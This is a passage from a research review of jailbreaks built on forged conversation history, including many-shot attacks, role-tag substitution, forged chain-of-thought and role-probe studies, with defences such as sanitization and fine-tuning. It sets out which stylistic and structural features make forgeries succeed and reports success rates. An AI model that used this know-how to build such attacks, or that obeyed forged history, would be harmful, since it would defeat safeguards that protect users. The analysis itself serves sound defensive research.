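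Rodríguez Salgado also varied how many of the three past actions were harmful, keeping the added system prompt sentence that tells the model to continue the pattern. With one harmful action, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 100% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 44%, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below. With two, GPT-5.5 reached 76%. The exact figures deserve some caution, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91% in the main test but about 70% in this one, with three harmful actions in both. The results also have limited application to jailbreaks, because someone who can forge only the history can't add the sentence to the system prompt. Without that sentence, the same harmful history had no effect on these four models.

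The UK's AI Security Institute runs a related test that gives the model a history of reasoning and actions that begin an attempt to sabotage safety research. The institute found no sabotage when models started without this history, but says the results with it "warrant close attention". Anthropic also tracks how easily prefilled text misleads its models, and reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6, although it resists misuse better overall.

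## Many invented exchanges, and whether their role labels matter

If a prompt shows the assistant answering questions about tides and leaves in couplets, those two answers are weak evidence that it will answer a question about bees the same way. Two hundred such answers are much stronger evidence, even for a model that normally answers in prose. Many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same accumulation of evidence, using tens to hundreds of compliant answers.

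Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, described the attack and measured how it grows with the number of examples. It became practical during 2023, when the longest context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once) grew from around 4,000 tokens to 10 million. The researchers had a model without safety training write the harmful answers, shuffled the exchanges and added a new request at the end. They ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, and judged the answers with a classifier that was 98% accurate. The share of harmful answers rose as follows:

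| Invented exchanges | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

The rates were still rising at the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. Some behaviour needed far fewer examples. About eight exchanges were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult more than half of the users who asked it ordinary questions. On yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, five models from four companies gave the undesirable answer almost every time after around 128 examples.

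### Examples as evidence about the assistant

If the examples work as evidence of how the assistant behaves, each compliant answer in the history should make another more likely, and varied examples should have more effect than similar ones. The results with mismatched topics fit this explanation. The attack failed on requests about deception when all the examples came from the discrimination category, but worked about as well as with matching examples when they came from every category except deception. Examples on one narrow topic could come from an assistant that makes an exception for that topic, while varied examples suggest one that rarely refuses anything. In most other categories, mismatched examples worked less well than matching ones, but adding more of them still made the attack more effective.

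This kind of learning also happens with harmless content. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, by Anil and colleagues, reports similar curves on six ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning given to the base model behind Claude 2.0. It also links the attack to in-context learning. If both rely on the same internal mechanism, developers may struggle to stop the attack without making the model worse at learning from harmless examples.

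### The power law

The researchers also tracked the NLL of harmful answers as the number of examples grew. Its average followed a power law:

NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

- n is the number of invented exchanges.
- C sets the height of the curve. With one exchange, the NLL is C + K.
- α is the exponent, which sets how quickly the NLL falls as the attacker adds exchanges.
- K is the floor that the NLL approaches when n becomes very large.

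If K is zero, taking logarithms gives log NLL = log C − α log n, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with intercept log C and slope −α. Researchers therefore describe defences by whether they change the intercept or the slope. Anil and colleagues treat the intercept as a measure of how well the attack works without examples, although the formula has no finite value at n = 0. They also fitted a variant that is finite at n = 0, and it described the results for small n more accurately.

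Suppose a model's harmful answer to a question is a single token, and the attacker wants its NLL to fall to 0.5, which is a probability of about 61%. With K = 0, the number of examples needed is (C / 0.5)^(1/α). For three invented models, this gives:

| C | α | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 256 |

Doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by four here, but would multiply it by 16 if α were 0.25. Halving α squares the number. Raising C may therefore be enough to defend a model with a short context window, because the attacker can't fit enough examples into it. But a longer window or a better set of examples can cancel the gain. Lowering α to nearly zero would stop extra examples from helping, and raising K above 0.5 would make the target unreachable with any number of examples.

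Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, raised the intercept without reducing the exponent. They then fine-tuned models on harmless replies to attack prompts containing up to ten invented exchanges, and tested them on prompts with up to 30. The intercept rose again, while the exponent and K hardly changed. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach the same probability.

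Adding a second jailbreak to each example also made harmful answers more likely at every length tested. Later methods, such as I-FSJ and the one in *PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025), are designed to make the examples themselves more effective.

### Why the effect might build up

The comparison with evidence explains why the curve falls, but not its shape. If a model assigned probability to only two possibilities, a compliant assistant and a refusing one, and each example multiplied the odds of the compliant one by the same factor, the NLL would fall exponentially once compliance became likely. That is much faster than a power law, so each new example must affect real models less than this simple calculation assumes.

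Anil and colleagues offer a different toy model, in which one part of the network averages over the examples. As the number of examples n grows, the average varies less from prompt to prompt, and the gap between the expected success probability and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. They didn't test whether real models work this way.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, looked for the build-up inside two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, at the end of a harmful request. With one invented exchange before the request, the activations resembled those for harmful requests on their own. With 2, 4 and 8 exchanges, the activations moved progressively closer to those for harmless requests,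 and with 16 they were closer to those than to the activations for harmful requests.

Chen and colleagues interpret this as temporary fine-tuning, in which reading the harmful examples has nearly the same effect as training on them. But their derivation assumes this equivalence, because it defines the activation after reading the examples as the activation after a small training step and then works out the direction of the shift. The formula also averages over the examples, so it doesn't explain why more of them should move the activations further. The shift may also be weak evidence of compliance. Ackerman and Panickssery found that the same Llama model still answered most harmful questions appropriately after 28 or 48 invented exchanges, though they used different questions from Chen and colleagues.

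Chen and colleagues also tested a defence that adds a single invented refusal after the user's request. They report that it substantially reduced attack success on both open models and on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argue that one refusal can have this effect because safety training gives it much more influence than a compliant answer, but its position probably matters too. When Anil and colleagues put 20 refusals before the 205 harmful examples, attack success on Claude 2.0 fell only from 61% to 54%. Models such as Llama process text from left to right, so a refusal added after the request can't change the activations at the request, as Chen and colleagues propose it does.

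Prompt length is another possible cause, since every added example lengthens the prompt. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks*, varied the topic, format and density of the examples in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They concluded that context length was the main factor in whether the attack worked. Some of the effect attributed to n in the power law may therefore come from length.

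### Changing the labels on Claude 2.0

None of this shows whether the role labels matter. An invented answer may influence the model because it has the assistant's label, or only because it is part of a long, regular pattern of questions and answers.

Anil and colleagues tested whether role labels matter, using invented exchanges in which the assistant insults people. The standard version used the same user and assistant labels as the model's training. One variant swapped the two labels, another translated them into another language, and a third replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". An April 2024 version of *Many-shot Jailbreaking* describes translating the dialogues rather than the labels. If that is correct, the translated variant doesn't test only the labels.

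The changes moved the intercept substantially but left the slope about the same. If anything, the attack became more effective. The researchers suggest that safety training had not covered prompts in these formats.

The test covered only about 2 to 32 examples, with NLLs of roughly 120 to 140. These values are so high because each is a sum over every token in an answer. With K = 0, a fall from 140 to 120 over that range gives an exponent of only about 0.06, so a modest change in the slope would be hard to see. A shallow slope on this scale can still be a large effect, because the same fall makes that exact answer nearly 500 million times more probable.

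Swapping the labels is the most informative change because it puts all the insults under the user's label. If the attack depended on the examples having the assistant's label, the swap should have weakened it. But the method scores every answer in one long prompt, so the scored answer has the same altered label as the examples before it, and the model only has to continue the pattern under that label. The test therefore can't show whether examples under one label would affect an answer under another.

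A further experiment suggests how a model can handle unfamiliar labels. Anil and colleagues measured the average difference between a model's activations at the user label and at the assistant label over 1,000 conversations. They then replaced the labels in other conversations with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at each word came to resemble those at the real label it replaced. This happened even when the conversation began with the assistant, which is unusual in training.

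So a model can learn from the conversation which label belongs to which speaker. This may be why the unfamiliar labels left the slope on Claude 2.0 about the same. But the similar slope doesn't establish that the model treated the text after "orange" as its own. A role probe, which reads the perceived role from the activations, can test that more directly.

### Substitute labels on Llama-3.1-8B

Ackerman and Panickssery compared genuine role tags with substitutes on Llama-3.1-8B, using up to 48 invented exchanges. The comparison matters in practice because a company that hosts a model can sanitize a user's message by removing role tokens, so an attacker would have to make up other labels. For each prompt, the researchers drew a new pair of substitutes at random from a set of plausible-looking tags and used it throughout.

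They used three sets of harmful questions and a set of insults built from the data of Anil and colleagues. Substitute labels significantly flattened the slope across all four sets. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers that the model wrote after the longest prompts. These are the shares of inappropriate answers, with a range where the two judges differed:

| Requests | Genuine tags | Substitute tags |
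|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 44–46% | 1% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21–22% | 0% |
| Insults | 96–97% | 54–73% |

With substitute tags, almost no jailbreaks succeeded on the three sets of harmful questions, but insults remained common. With only four examples, genuine tags produced insults in 42% of answers and substitutes in 40% to 51%, so there was no clear difference. Genuine tags had an advantage only in the longer prompts.

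One plausible reason for the contrast is that an insulting tone can be added to any answer, and the question itself gives the model no reason to refuse. A harmful question can trigger a refusal by itself, so it is harder for the examples to elicit an answer. With genuine tags, they succeeded in a fifth to almost half of cases.

These results show that removing role tokens can help, but they don't isolate the effect of the assistant label. With genuine tags, each invented answer is in its own assistant turn, whereas the substitute format puts the whole dialogue inside one user message, and the model then replies in a real assistant turn. Switching formats therefore changes the labels, the turn boundaries and the role of the surrounding text all at once. In the substitute format, the model also has to carry the behaviour over from a quoted dialogue to its own reply, which genuine tags make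 unnecessary.

Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the small model had trouble understanding the unfamiliar tags. If so, a larger model that reads them correctly would benefit less from sanitization. The insults persisted, however, so the small model probably understood the tags at least in part.

### Training a model to break the pattern

The same researchers fine-tuned the model on around 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks in which the assistant finally refuses, or answers politely after a series of insults. Half of these attacks used genuine role tags, and half used substitute tags inside a user message. The rest of the examples included ordinary conversations and number sequences, meant to preserve the model's conversational skills and its ability to learn from examples.

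Fine-tuning flattened the slope further and often eliminated it. With genuine tags, the share of inappropriate answers after the longest prompts fell to 0–4% on all four sets. It was also at most 4% for the two sets of harmful questions from sources not used in training. With substitute tags, it was at most 3%. Combining fine-tuning with sanitization gave the best NLL results, with a flatter slope and higher values overall.

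The attack might still work with more examples. On the first set of harmful questions, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that jailbreaks begin when the NLL falls to about 1.0. They extended the fine-tuned model's curve and expected it to reach that level after roughly 256 examples. That would take around 32,000 tokens, four times the 8,192-token window they used. The estimate assumes that the curve continues unchanged well beyond the tested range.

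Most of the tests found little cost to the model's other abilities:

- The model refused fewer harmless requests that merely looked harmful, and still refused the toxic ones.
- It performed almost identically on a task where it had to learn from examples to label digits as odd or even.
- On MT-Bench, a test of conversation over several turns, its average score went from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, which is within the margin of error.
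- In ordinary conversations, the judges rated its answers as appropriate, but preferred the original model's when they saw both. For instance, in conversations from the public site Chatbot Arena, they chose the original in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model in 18% to 22%.

The last result seems to reflect a change of style, since the fine-tuned model gave fewer explanations and lists. More varied conversations in the training data might prevent this change. None of the tests requires the model to copy a harmless style from invented assistant turns, such as the rhymes a children's book publisher might want. A model that had learned to ignore such turns could still pass the digit test, because the examples for that kind of task normally go in the user's message.

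The researchers tried changing the model's activations to mark each stretch of text as the user's or the assistant's. Small changes did nothing to stop the attack, and larger ones disrupted ordinary learning from examples. Fine-tuning the model to use these marks didn't reliably improve on ordinary fine-tuning. In another experiment, they also trained the model on some of the invented assistant's answers. This greatly flattened the slope, but they rejected the method because it could teach the model to behave badly.

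### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies got different results when they changed the role labels. Anil and colleagues changed them only on the insults and found about the same slope as before. Ackerman and Panickssery found a flatter slope on all four of their sets, including the insults. Anil and colleagues' test on Claude 2.0 stopped at about 32 examples, so a modest flattening would have been hard to see.

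The studies also differ on whether changing the labels strengthens the attack. The changed labels seemed to help against Claude 2.0, but on Llama-3.1-8B they reduced the number of insults after 48 examples. The studies used different models and different labels. "Question" and "Answer" have an obvious meaning, while a random pair of tags gives a small model less information. The position of the final answer is probably at least as important. On Claude 2.0 the answer continued the dialogue under the changed labels, while on Llama it came after the dialogue, in a genuine assistant turn.

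The way each study calculates the NLL explains less. Anil and colleagues add up the NLL over an answer's tokens, while Ackerman and Panickssery use the average per token. For an answer of T tokens, the conversion is

(C·n^(−α) + K) / T = (C/T)·n^(−α) + K/T

so C and K become smaller and α stays the same. The two measures can still give different slopes for a set of answers of mixed length, because long answers have more weight in a sum.

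Fitting a straight line to log NLL can cause a bigger problem because it ignores K. Suppose C = 2, α = 0.5 and K = 0.5. After 16 examples, the NLL is 1, and the floor, K, makes up half of it. On logarithmic axes, the curve at that point is only half as steep as α implies. A treatment that raised the floor would therefore look like one that reduced α. Either would improve safety, but the difference matters when researchers extrapolate the line to hundreds of examples.

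The studies also disagree on fine-tuning. Both groups trained models to resist the attack, but only Ackerman and Panickssery removed much of the slope. They attribute this to the substitute labels in their training data and say that the model doesn't generalize beyond its training set without them. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Anil and colleagues found that the slope persisted even when the model didn't have to handle new labels. The training examples also differed in length. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 harmful questions or 65 insults and tested with up to 48, so their tests stayed within the lengths the model had seen. Anil and colleagues trained with up to ten and tested with up to 30.

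A decisive comparison of labels would test the same models, including some large current ones, on the same examples in the same order, followed by the same request. The invented answers would appear under genuine assistant tags, genuine user tags, or substitute tags, with the same turn boundaries and total number of tokens. The final answer would always be in a genuine assistant turn. Embedding the dialogue in a single user message would be a separate condition. For both insults and harmful questions, the researchers would estimate C, α and K separately and also judge the models' written answers.

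If the assistant label has an effect of its own, the answers under it should remain more influential even after the model has had many exchanges to learn the other labels. If the label only helps the model find the pattern, its advantage should shrink as the history grows. Fine-tuning needs a similar test, in which researchers train one copy of a model with substitute labels and another without, then attack both with many more examples than they saw in training.

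## Whether the model takes the text for its own

If a user pastes the rhyming history into a single message, the chat template gives the couplets the user role, which is their marked role. The model's activations may still assign them the assistant role, which is then their perceived role. The model's next answer can't show which role it perceives, because it may continue in rhyme even if it recognizes the couplets as someone else's text.

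Ye and colleagues tried to read the role a model assigns to a text directly from the model's activations. They use "role confusion" for a mismatch between this perceived role and the one given by the role tokens around the text (its tags), and argue that it explains prompt injection, in which a model obeys text from an untrusted source. In their account, the perceived role depends mainly on how the text sounds, and the tags have little influence.

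### How a role probe works

At each layer of the network, a token's activation is a list of a few thousand numbers. A role probe is a linear classifier that takes one token's activation at one layer and estimates the token's role. For an activation h, the score for role r is

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

Here wᵣ is a list of weights and bᵣ a constant, both learned in training. The sum covers every role, so the scores for one token add up to 100%. Ye and colleagues average each role's score over a passage and call the result its userness, toolness, assistantness or systemness. They call the reasoning score "CoTness", after "chain of thought".

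A classifier trained on ordinary conversations, with each token labelled by its tags, could label most tokens correctly from style alone, because style and tags are correlated in such data. User messages are often short questions, for example, while reasoning often consists of clipped notes. If the classifier relied on style, its scores would not measure the effect of the tags.

The researchers therefore took passages of web text that weren't conversations and wrapped each one separately in the tags of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. This gave about 1,250 sequences per model. A passage about beekeeping, for example, would appear five times, each time with a different label. Because the wording is the same each time, a classifier that relied on it would be right only one time in five. To do better, it would have to use the effect of the tags on the activations.

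Position could also reveal the role, because a reasoning model's answer follows its reasoning and so starts later in the sequence. To prevent this, the researchers put random filler in the reasoning before each assistant passage, and matching filler at the start of the sequences for the other roles.

These controls limit what the probe can learn from, but it may still respond to more than tags when applied to real conversations. If the network represents "has reasoning tags" and "sounds like reasoning" in overlapping ways, a probe trained on the tags will also respond to the style. Ye and colleagues found this overlap, and their argument depends on it.

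### The same words under different tags

Their main example is a conversation in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. There are two user messages, and the model reasons and answers after each. The researchers ran the text through the model with correct tags, with no tags, and with the whole conversation inside one pair of user tags. These are the average scores at the middle layer:

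| Text and score | Correct tags | No tags | User tags around everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Answers, assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User messages, userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |

Removing the tags or using the wrong ones changed very little. When every token was tagged as user, userness was only 2% for the reasoning and 1% for the answers.

To check that this wasn't limited to one conversation, the researchers took user messages from 200 real conversations and had four open models each write their own answers. They compared correct tags with a version that put the whole conversation inside tool tags, which resembles how attacks reach an agent through a tool result.

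| Model | User text, userness: user tags | User text, userness: tool tags | Answers, assistantness: assistant tags | Answers, assistantness: tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 88% | 97% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 85% | 100% | 93% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88% | 79% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84% | 76% | 93% | 90% |

Under tool tags, the scores fell by only 2 to 12 percentage points, and toolness never exceeded 20%. If the tags determined the perceived role, the scores should have been close to zero. The pattern was similar from the early layers to the late ones. Tags therefore affect the score somewhat, but much less than style does.

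Position can outweigh tags too. On gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of a sequence had a systemness close to 100%, while a genuine system prompt that began at token 100 had about 5%.

### Forged reasoning

To test whether role confusion affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues designed an attack that forges reasoning instead of answers. A second language model writes a passage that imitates the target model's reasoning and concludes that a harmful request is allowed. The attacker puts this passage in the user message with the request. The target model should treat the conclusion as an unsupported claim if it identified the passage as user text, but would be more likely to act on it if it mistook the passage for its own reasoning.

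Across six OpenAI models from 2025 and 313 harmful requests, direct requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0–4% of the time. With forged reasoning, the success rate was above 80% on the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% on the three GPT-5 models. The attack also worked when the forged reasoning was in a web page that an agent was reading. It raised the rate at which agents leaked a private file from at most 2% of attempts (26% for gpt-oss-20b) to 56–70%.

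The quality of the argument made little difference. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded in 60% of cases and plausible ones in 63%. Style mattered far more. Success fell from 61% to 10% when the second model rewrote the forgeries in ordinary prose but kept the argument.

The researchers also changed one feature of the style at a time:

| Change to the forged reasoning | CoTness | Success rate |
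|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75% | 58% |
| Most typical two-word phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Clipped fragments turned into full sentences | 42% | 26% |
| Complete rewrite | 20% | 10% |

The paper presents this table as results for gpt-oss-20b, but it also reports 61% and 10% as the averages for all six models, and elsewhere it reports more than 80% for gpt-oss-20b. In another analysis of the same model, it reports a CoTness of 29% for the rewritten forgeries. The order of the rows is therefore more reliable than the exact values.

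Details as small as a space before a word can affect the CoTness score. Many tokenizers assign a word one number at the start of a passage and another after a space. Reasoning in gpt-oss-20b starts directly after a marker, so its first word has no space before it. The form of "The" without a space strongly raised CoTness, while the form with a space didn't.

Across all 313 requests, the forged reasoning had an average CoTness of 79% on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. A forgery can't be more the model's own than its genuine reasoning is, so CoTness is better understood as a measure of how closely text resembles the model's reasoning than of how strongly the model believes it wrote the text.

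Ye and colleagues then sorted 626 attempts, half with the original forgeries and half with the rewritten ones, by CoTness. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. Pooling the two kinds of forgery could produce much of this apparent dose-response relationship, because the originals have high scores and usually succeed, while the rewritten versions have low scores and usually fail. Success would rise with CoTness even if CoTness didn't predict it within either kind, and the paper doesn't report separate curves.

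Their experiment on ordinary agent attacks handles this problem better. They hid the same command in web pages and varied only the text around it, using 212 templates, some of which stated that the command came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Userness still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role the template declared. Its coefficient in their logistic regression was 6.0, so a rise of 10 percentage points in userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

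### From a score to a cause

These experiments change the text and measure both the score and the behaviour, so they show that style affects whether a forgery succeeds. They don't show that style does so by changing the perceived role, because the rewrite may have changed something else that matters. For instance, the second model was told to remove repetition and unusual terminology as well as odd syntax, which may have made the forged policy sound less official. The success of absurd justifications suggests that the logic of the argument matters little, but those forgeries still imitated the model's reasoning and cited a policy.

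A more direct test changes the activations but not the text. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, but with a different meaning of "role". It distinguishes commands that the model should carry out from commands that it should treat as data, such as one inside a note that the user wants summarized. The AUROC of the paper's probe is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen instruction above a randomly chosen piece of data, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe reached 0.92 on both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even when the researchers reversed the link between role and quotation marks that had held in training.

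They then took the direction d that leads from the average activation for data to the average for instructions, scaled to length 1. They used two prompts, one that called for a weather tool and one for a calculator, and swapped only the part of the activation along this direction:

h′ = h + d (d · (h_D − h))

Here h is the activation of the edited prompt and h_D is that of the other prompt. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the swap never changed the model's choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, although the role was readable before the swap became effective. At layers 18 to 22, the swap changed the choice in 82–98% of cases. Swapping everything except this part changed the choice in only 4–7% of cases.

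A probe can read a signal at a layer where editing that signal has no effect. The strong effect in later layers is hard to interpret because both prompts were genuine instructions. The swap didn't turn an instruction into data, and the direction may carry information about the choice of tool as well as role.

In a simple test, reducing the activation along the role direction cut attack success from 46% to 26%. In more realistic attacks through Slack messages, it left the success rate close to the usual 35%, while a direction that Yu and colleagues had derived from earlier successful and failed attacks reduced it to 21%. The models were small, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and distinguishing instructions from data is not the same as distinguishing speakers. But the results show why reading a role accurately isn't enough to establish that it drives behaviour.

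Another difficulty is that the probe is linear, so it adds up everything in the activation that points towards a role, and a large contribution from style can hide the effect of the tags. Suppose there are only two roles, and the probe computes the log-odds of reasoning over user. Reasoning style adds 4, reasoning tags add 2 and user tags subtract 2. With reasoning tags, the total is 6 and the score is 99.8%. With user tags, the total is 2 and the score is still 88%. The tags seem to hardly matter, although switching them changes the odds by a factor of about 55.

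The network might also record the tags in a part of the activation that the probe doesn't use. Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's activations. Their results support a weaker claim, that style dominates this probe's score. They defend the linear assumption by pointing out that tags, style and plain declarations of a role all affect the same score, and that the score predicts whether attacks succeed. This is good evidence that the score measures something relevant, but it doesn't rule out a separate record of the tags.

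Outside researchers can't probe closed models, because they have no access to the activations, but they can ask such a model who sent a piece of text. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026). They placed misleading text in a conversation and asked the model whether the message containing a certain snippet was a tool result. In one version, a single message contained the text of several real messages, so only the content was misleading. In another, imitation markers surrounded random web text, so only the structure was misleading.

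Gemini 3.6 Flash was fooled by structure but rarely by content, while GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content. Qwen3.5-27B was wrong every time in both versions. The importance of style thus seems to vary between models. The comparison is approximate because the results depended on the wording of the question, and the researchers used whichever imitation markers worked best on each model.

They also offer a reason why models rely on unsafe cues. The correct rule is simply to find the last genuine marker and read the role name after it, and they prove that a two-layer network can do this. In ordinary training conversations, however, the content and the markers almost always indicate the same role, so training does little to favor the correct rule. A small network they trained on artificial conversations learned to infer the role from the content, and further training to ignore misleading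 content made it vulnerable to imitation markers instead.

Edelman and colleagues also used Ye and colleagues' method to train probes on two newer open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. Even the best of more than 100 probe versions per model was worse at detecting successful attacks than probes trained on whole conversations of random tokens. The earlier method trains probes only on single messages, not on normal exchanges between speakers. The exact percentages therefore depend partly on how researchers train the probe.

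The newer probes were also harder to manipulate than the model's own answers about who sent the text. When an attack included an instruction to describe everything as tool output, Gemma 4 31B no longer attributed any of the planted text to the user, but the probes still flagged every case. An attacker could interfere in the same way with the earlier test that asks a model to repeat its last reply.

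### Role scores against matched harmless text

The format of a prompt affects a model's activations, so a detector may seem to recognize attacks when it only recognizes their format. Gupta and Tembey (2026) controlled for this in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, which compares five internal signals, one of them based on role probes. They used the same template for every prompt, with a standard system message and a user message containing a trusted task and external content. For each of two open models, they compared 2,000 attacks with 1,000 harmless prompts in this format.

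The table compares the role probe with Attention Tracker, an existing method that measures how far the model's attention has moved from the trusted task to the external content. The AUROC figures show how well each signal separates attacks from harmless prompts.

| Signal | Model | All attacks | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
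| Role probe | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention Tracker | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Attention Tracker | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

A successful attack had a higher role score than a harmless prompt about four times in five. Both used the same template, so the template can't explain the difference. On both models, successful attacks also scored higher than failed ones, as expected from role confusion. These results make the association more credible and extend it to two newer models.

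However, the association is not very strong. On Gemma, the probe distinguished failed attacks from harmless prompts almost as well as it distinguished successful ones, so it can apparently classify text as privileged even when that text doesn't control the model. Attention Tracker separated successful attacks from harmless prompts better than the probe did on both models. The two explanations may be compatible, because a model might attend more to external content when it represents that content as privileged.

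The study also uses a different role score from the original work. It measures systemness, whereas Ye and colleagues used CoTness and userness to predict success. The trusted task and the external content were both in the user message, so userness would have been a poor way to tell them apart. Gupta and Tembey describe their version as exploratory and not a strict reproduction. On gpt-oss-20b, systemness depended mostly on position, so the length and placement of the external content could have influenced the scores here too.

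The selection of attacks may also have affected the results. The researchers replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, which make up 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen and 234 of the 569 on Gemma. The strengthened versions add text that presents the planted instruction as authoritative, and this wording might raise systemness by itself. It can't explain the whole pattern, since the gap between successful and failed attacks was larger on Qwen, which had far fewer of these replacements. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that differences in wording, length and type of attack might explain some of their results. They didn't edit any activations, so they didn't test whether role confusion causes attacks to succeed.

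### Invented answers

The evidence that role confusion predicts success concerns forged reasoning and text that sounds like a user. None of these studies measured assistantness, the relevant score for invented assistant answers, in a jailbreak that uses them. The closest results are for answers placed inside the wrong tags, where assistantness stayed at 85–98% under tool tags and 92% under user tags. In both tests, Ye and colleagues used answers the tested model had written itself, because they wanted to measure how a model perceives its own style.

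An attacker's invented answers often come from another model or a person, so they may match the target model's style less closely than its own answers do, and their assistantness could be lower. The studies didn't test whether assistantness predicts compliance, so even high assistantness might not make the model comply more often.

In some of their attacks on agents, Edelman and colleagues planted text that imitated an earlier model reply followed by a new user request. Models carried out the planted task 63% to 104% as often as when a real user asked for it. The researchers didn't test the attack without the fake reply, so its contribution is unknown. In one example, their probe classified both the user and the assistant parts of the forged conversation as something other than tool output. But the probe distinguishes only tool text from everything else, so it can't show whether the model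 took the assistant part for its own.

The role the model is likely to perceive also depends on how the invented answer reaches it. Client-supplied history can match a genuine conversation token for token, in which case the model perceives the same role. In a dialogue embedded in a user message, the tags mark the invented answer as user text, but the results on style suggest that the model would still perceive an answer in its usual style as assistant text.

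Separate turns worked better than an embedded dialogue in the comparison by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, and many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B were much weaker with substitute tags inside a user message. These results suggest that style isn't the only factor, because if it were, an embedded dialogue should work about as well as separate turns. The models in these tests may rely more on structure than the ones that Ye and colleagues probed. Or they may represent the embedded answers as their own, but the answers have their full effect only in separate turns.

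Ye and colleagues suggest that role confusion might also help explain many-shot jailbreaking. The CoTness of a forged passage started low and rose over its length, so a long series of invented answers might gradually increase confusion until the model complies. They didn't test this. They measured the rise within short forged passages, whereas a many-shot prompt is far longer and can change speaker hundreds of times.

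## Why assistant text might weigh more than other text

Even if a model takes an invented answer for its own, it doesn't have to follow it. It can correct a mistake in its last reply, or go back to prose after two replies in verse. An explanation of these attacks therefore has to say why text in the assistant's turn would influence the next answer more than the same text from a user. The usual argument combines four claims:

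- In training, assistant text is safe and comes from the model itself, so the model learns to rely on it.
- Safety training teaches the model to examine what users write, but rarely what it has supposedly written itself.
- What the assistant said earlier is good evidence of what it will say next.
- An argument persuades a model more when the prompt credits the model with it.

Each claim could be true without the others. Two rival explanations don't rely on any of them. One is that role tokens simply prompt the model to start answering. The other is that refusal depends on the template tokens around a request.

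### Reliance on text that was always safe

The assistant's answers in training conversations mostly stay within limits on harmful content, so the model rarely sees assistant text that calls for caution. *Trojan Horse Prompting* (Duan and Qian, 2025) describes a jailbreak that forges a message from the model. It argues that such training leads a model to treat anything under the assistant label as a trusted part of the conversation, and compares this to source amnesia, in which a person remembers a fact but not where they learned it.

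The training data alone doesn't establish that a model gives assistant text extra weight. If every earlier answer in the examples is sound, a model that does so and a model that weighs all text by its content will perform equally well on them. The examples don't determine which of the two the model becomes, and they include nothing like a harmful invented answer. Assistant text also doesn't always come from the model itself. The reasoning version of Mellum2, for instance, learned to continue from earlier answers that its developers had supplied. Role probes can't show whether a model gives assistant text extra weight either, because it may represent a text as its own without doing so.

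Researchers could use a harmless false claim, such as that wind causes the tides, to test whether models rely more on assistant text than on user text. The claim would appear under the assistant label in one condition and the user label in the other, and a later question would depend on what causes the tides. If models rely more on assistant text, they should repeat the error more often when it has the assistant label. To show that training causes the difference, researchers would also need to test a second copy of the model, trained on conversations in which the assistant often corrects its earlier answers.

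### Scrutiny of users but not of the model's own past

Duan and Qian call their main idea the asymmetric safety alignment hypothesis. It concerns both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the developers train it to produce the kind that ranks highly. In both, most safety examples start with a harmful request from a user. Training therefore raises

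P(refusal | r = user, c = harmful)

where r is the role of a message and c is its content. According to the hypothesis, training does little for

P(self-correction | r = model, c = harmful, c not in the actual history)

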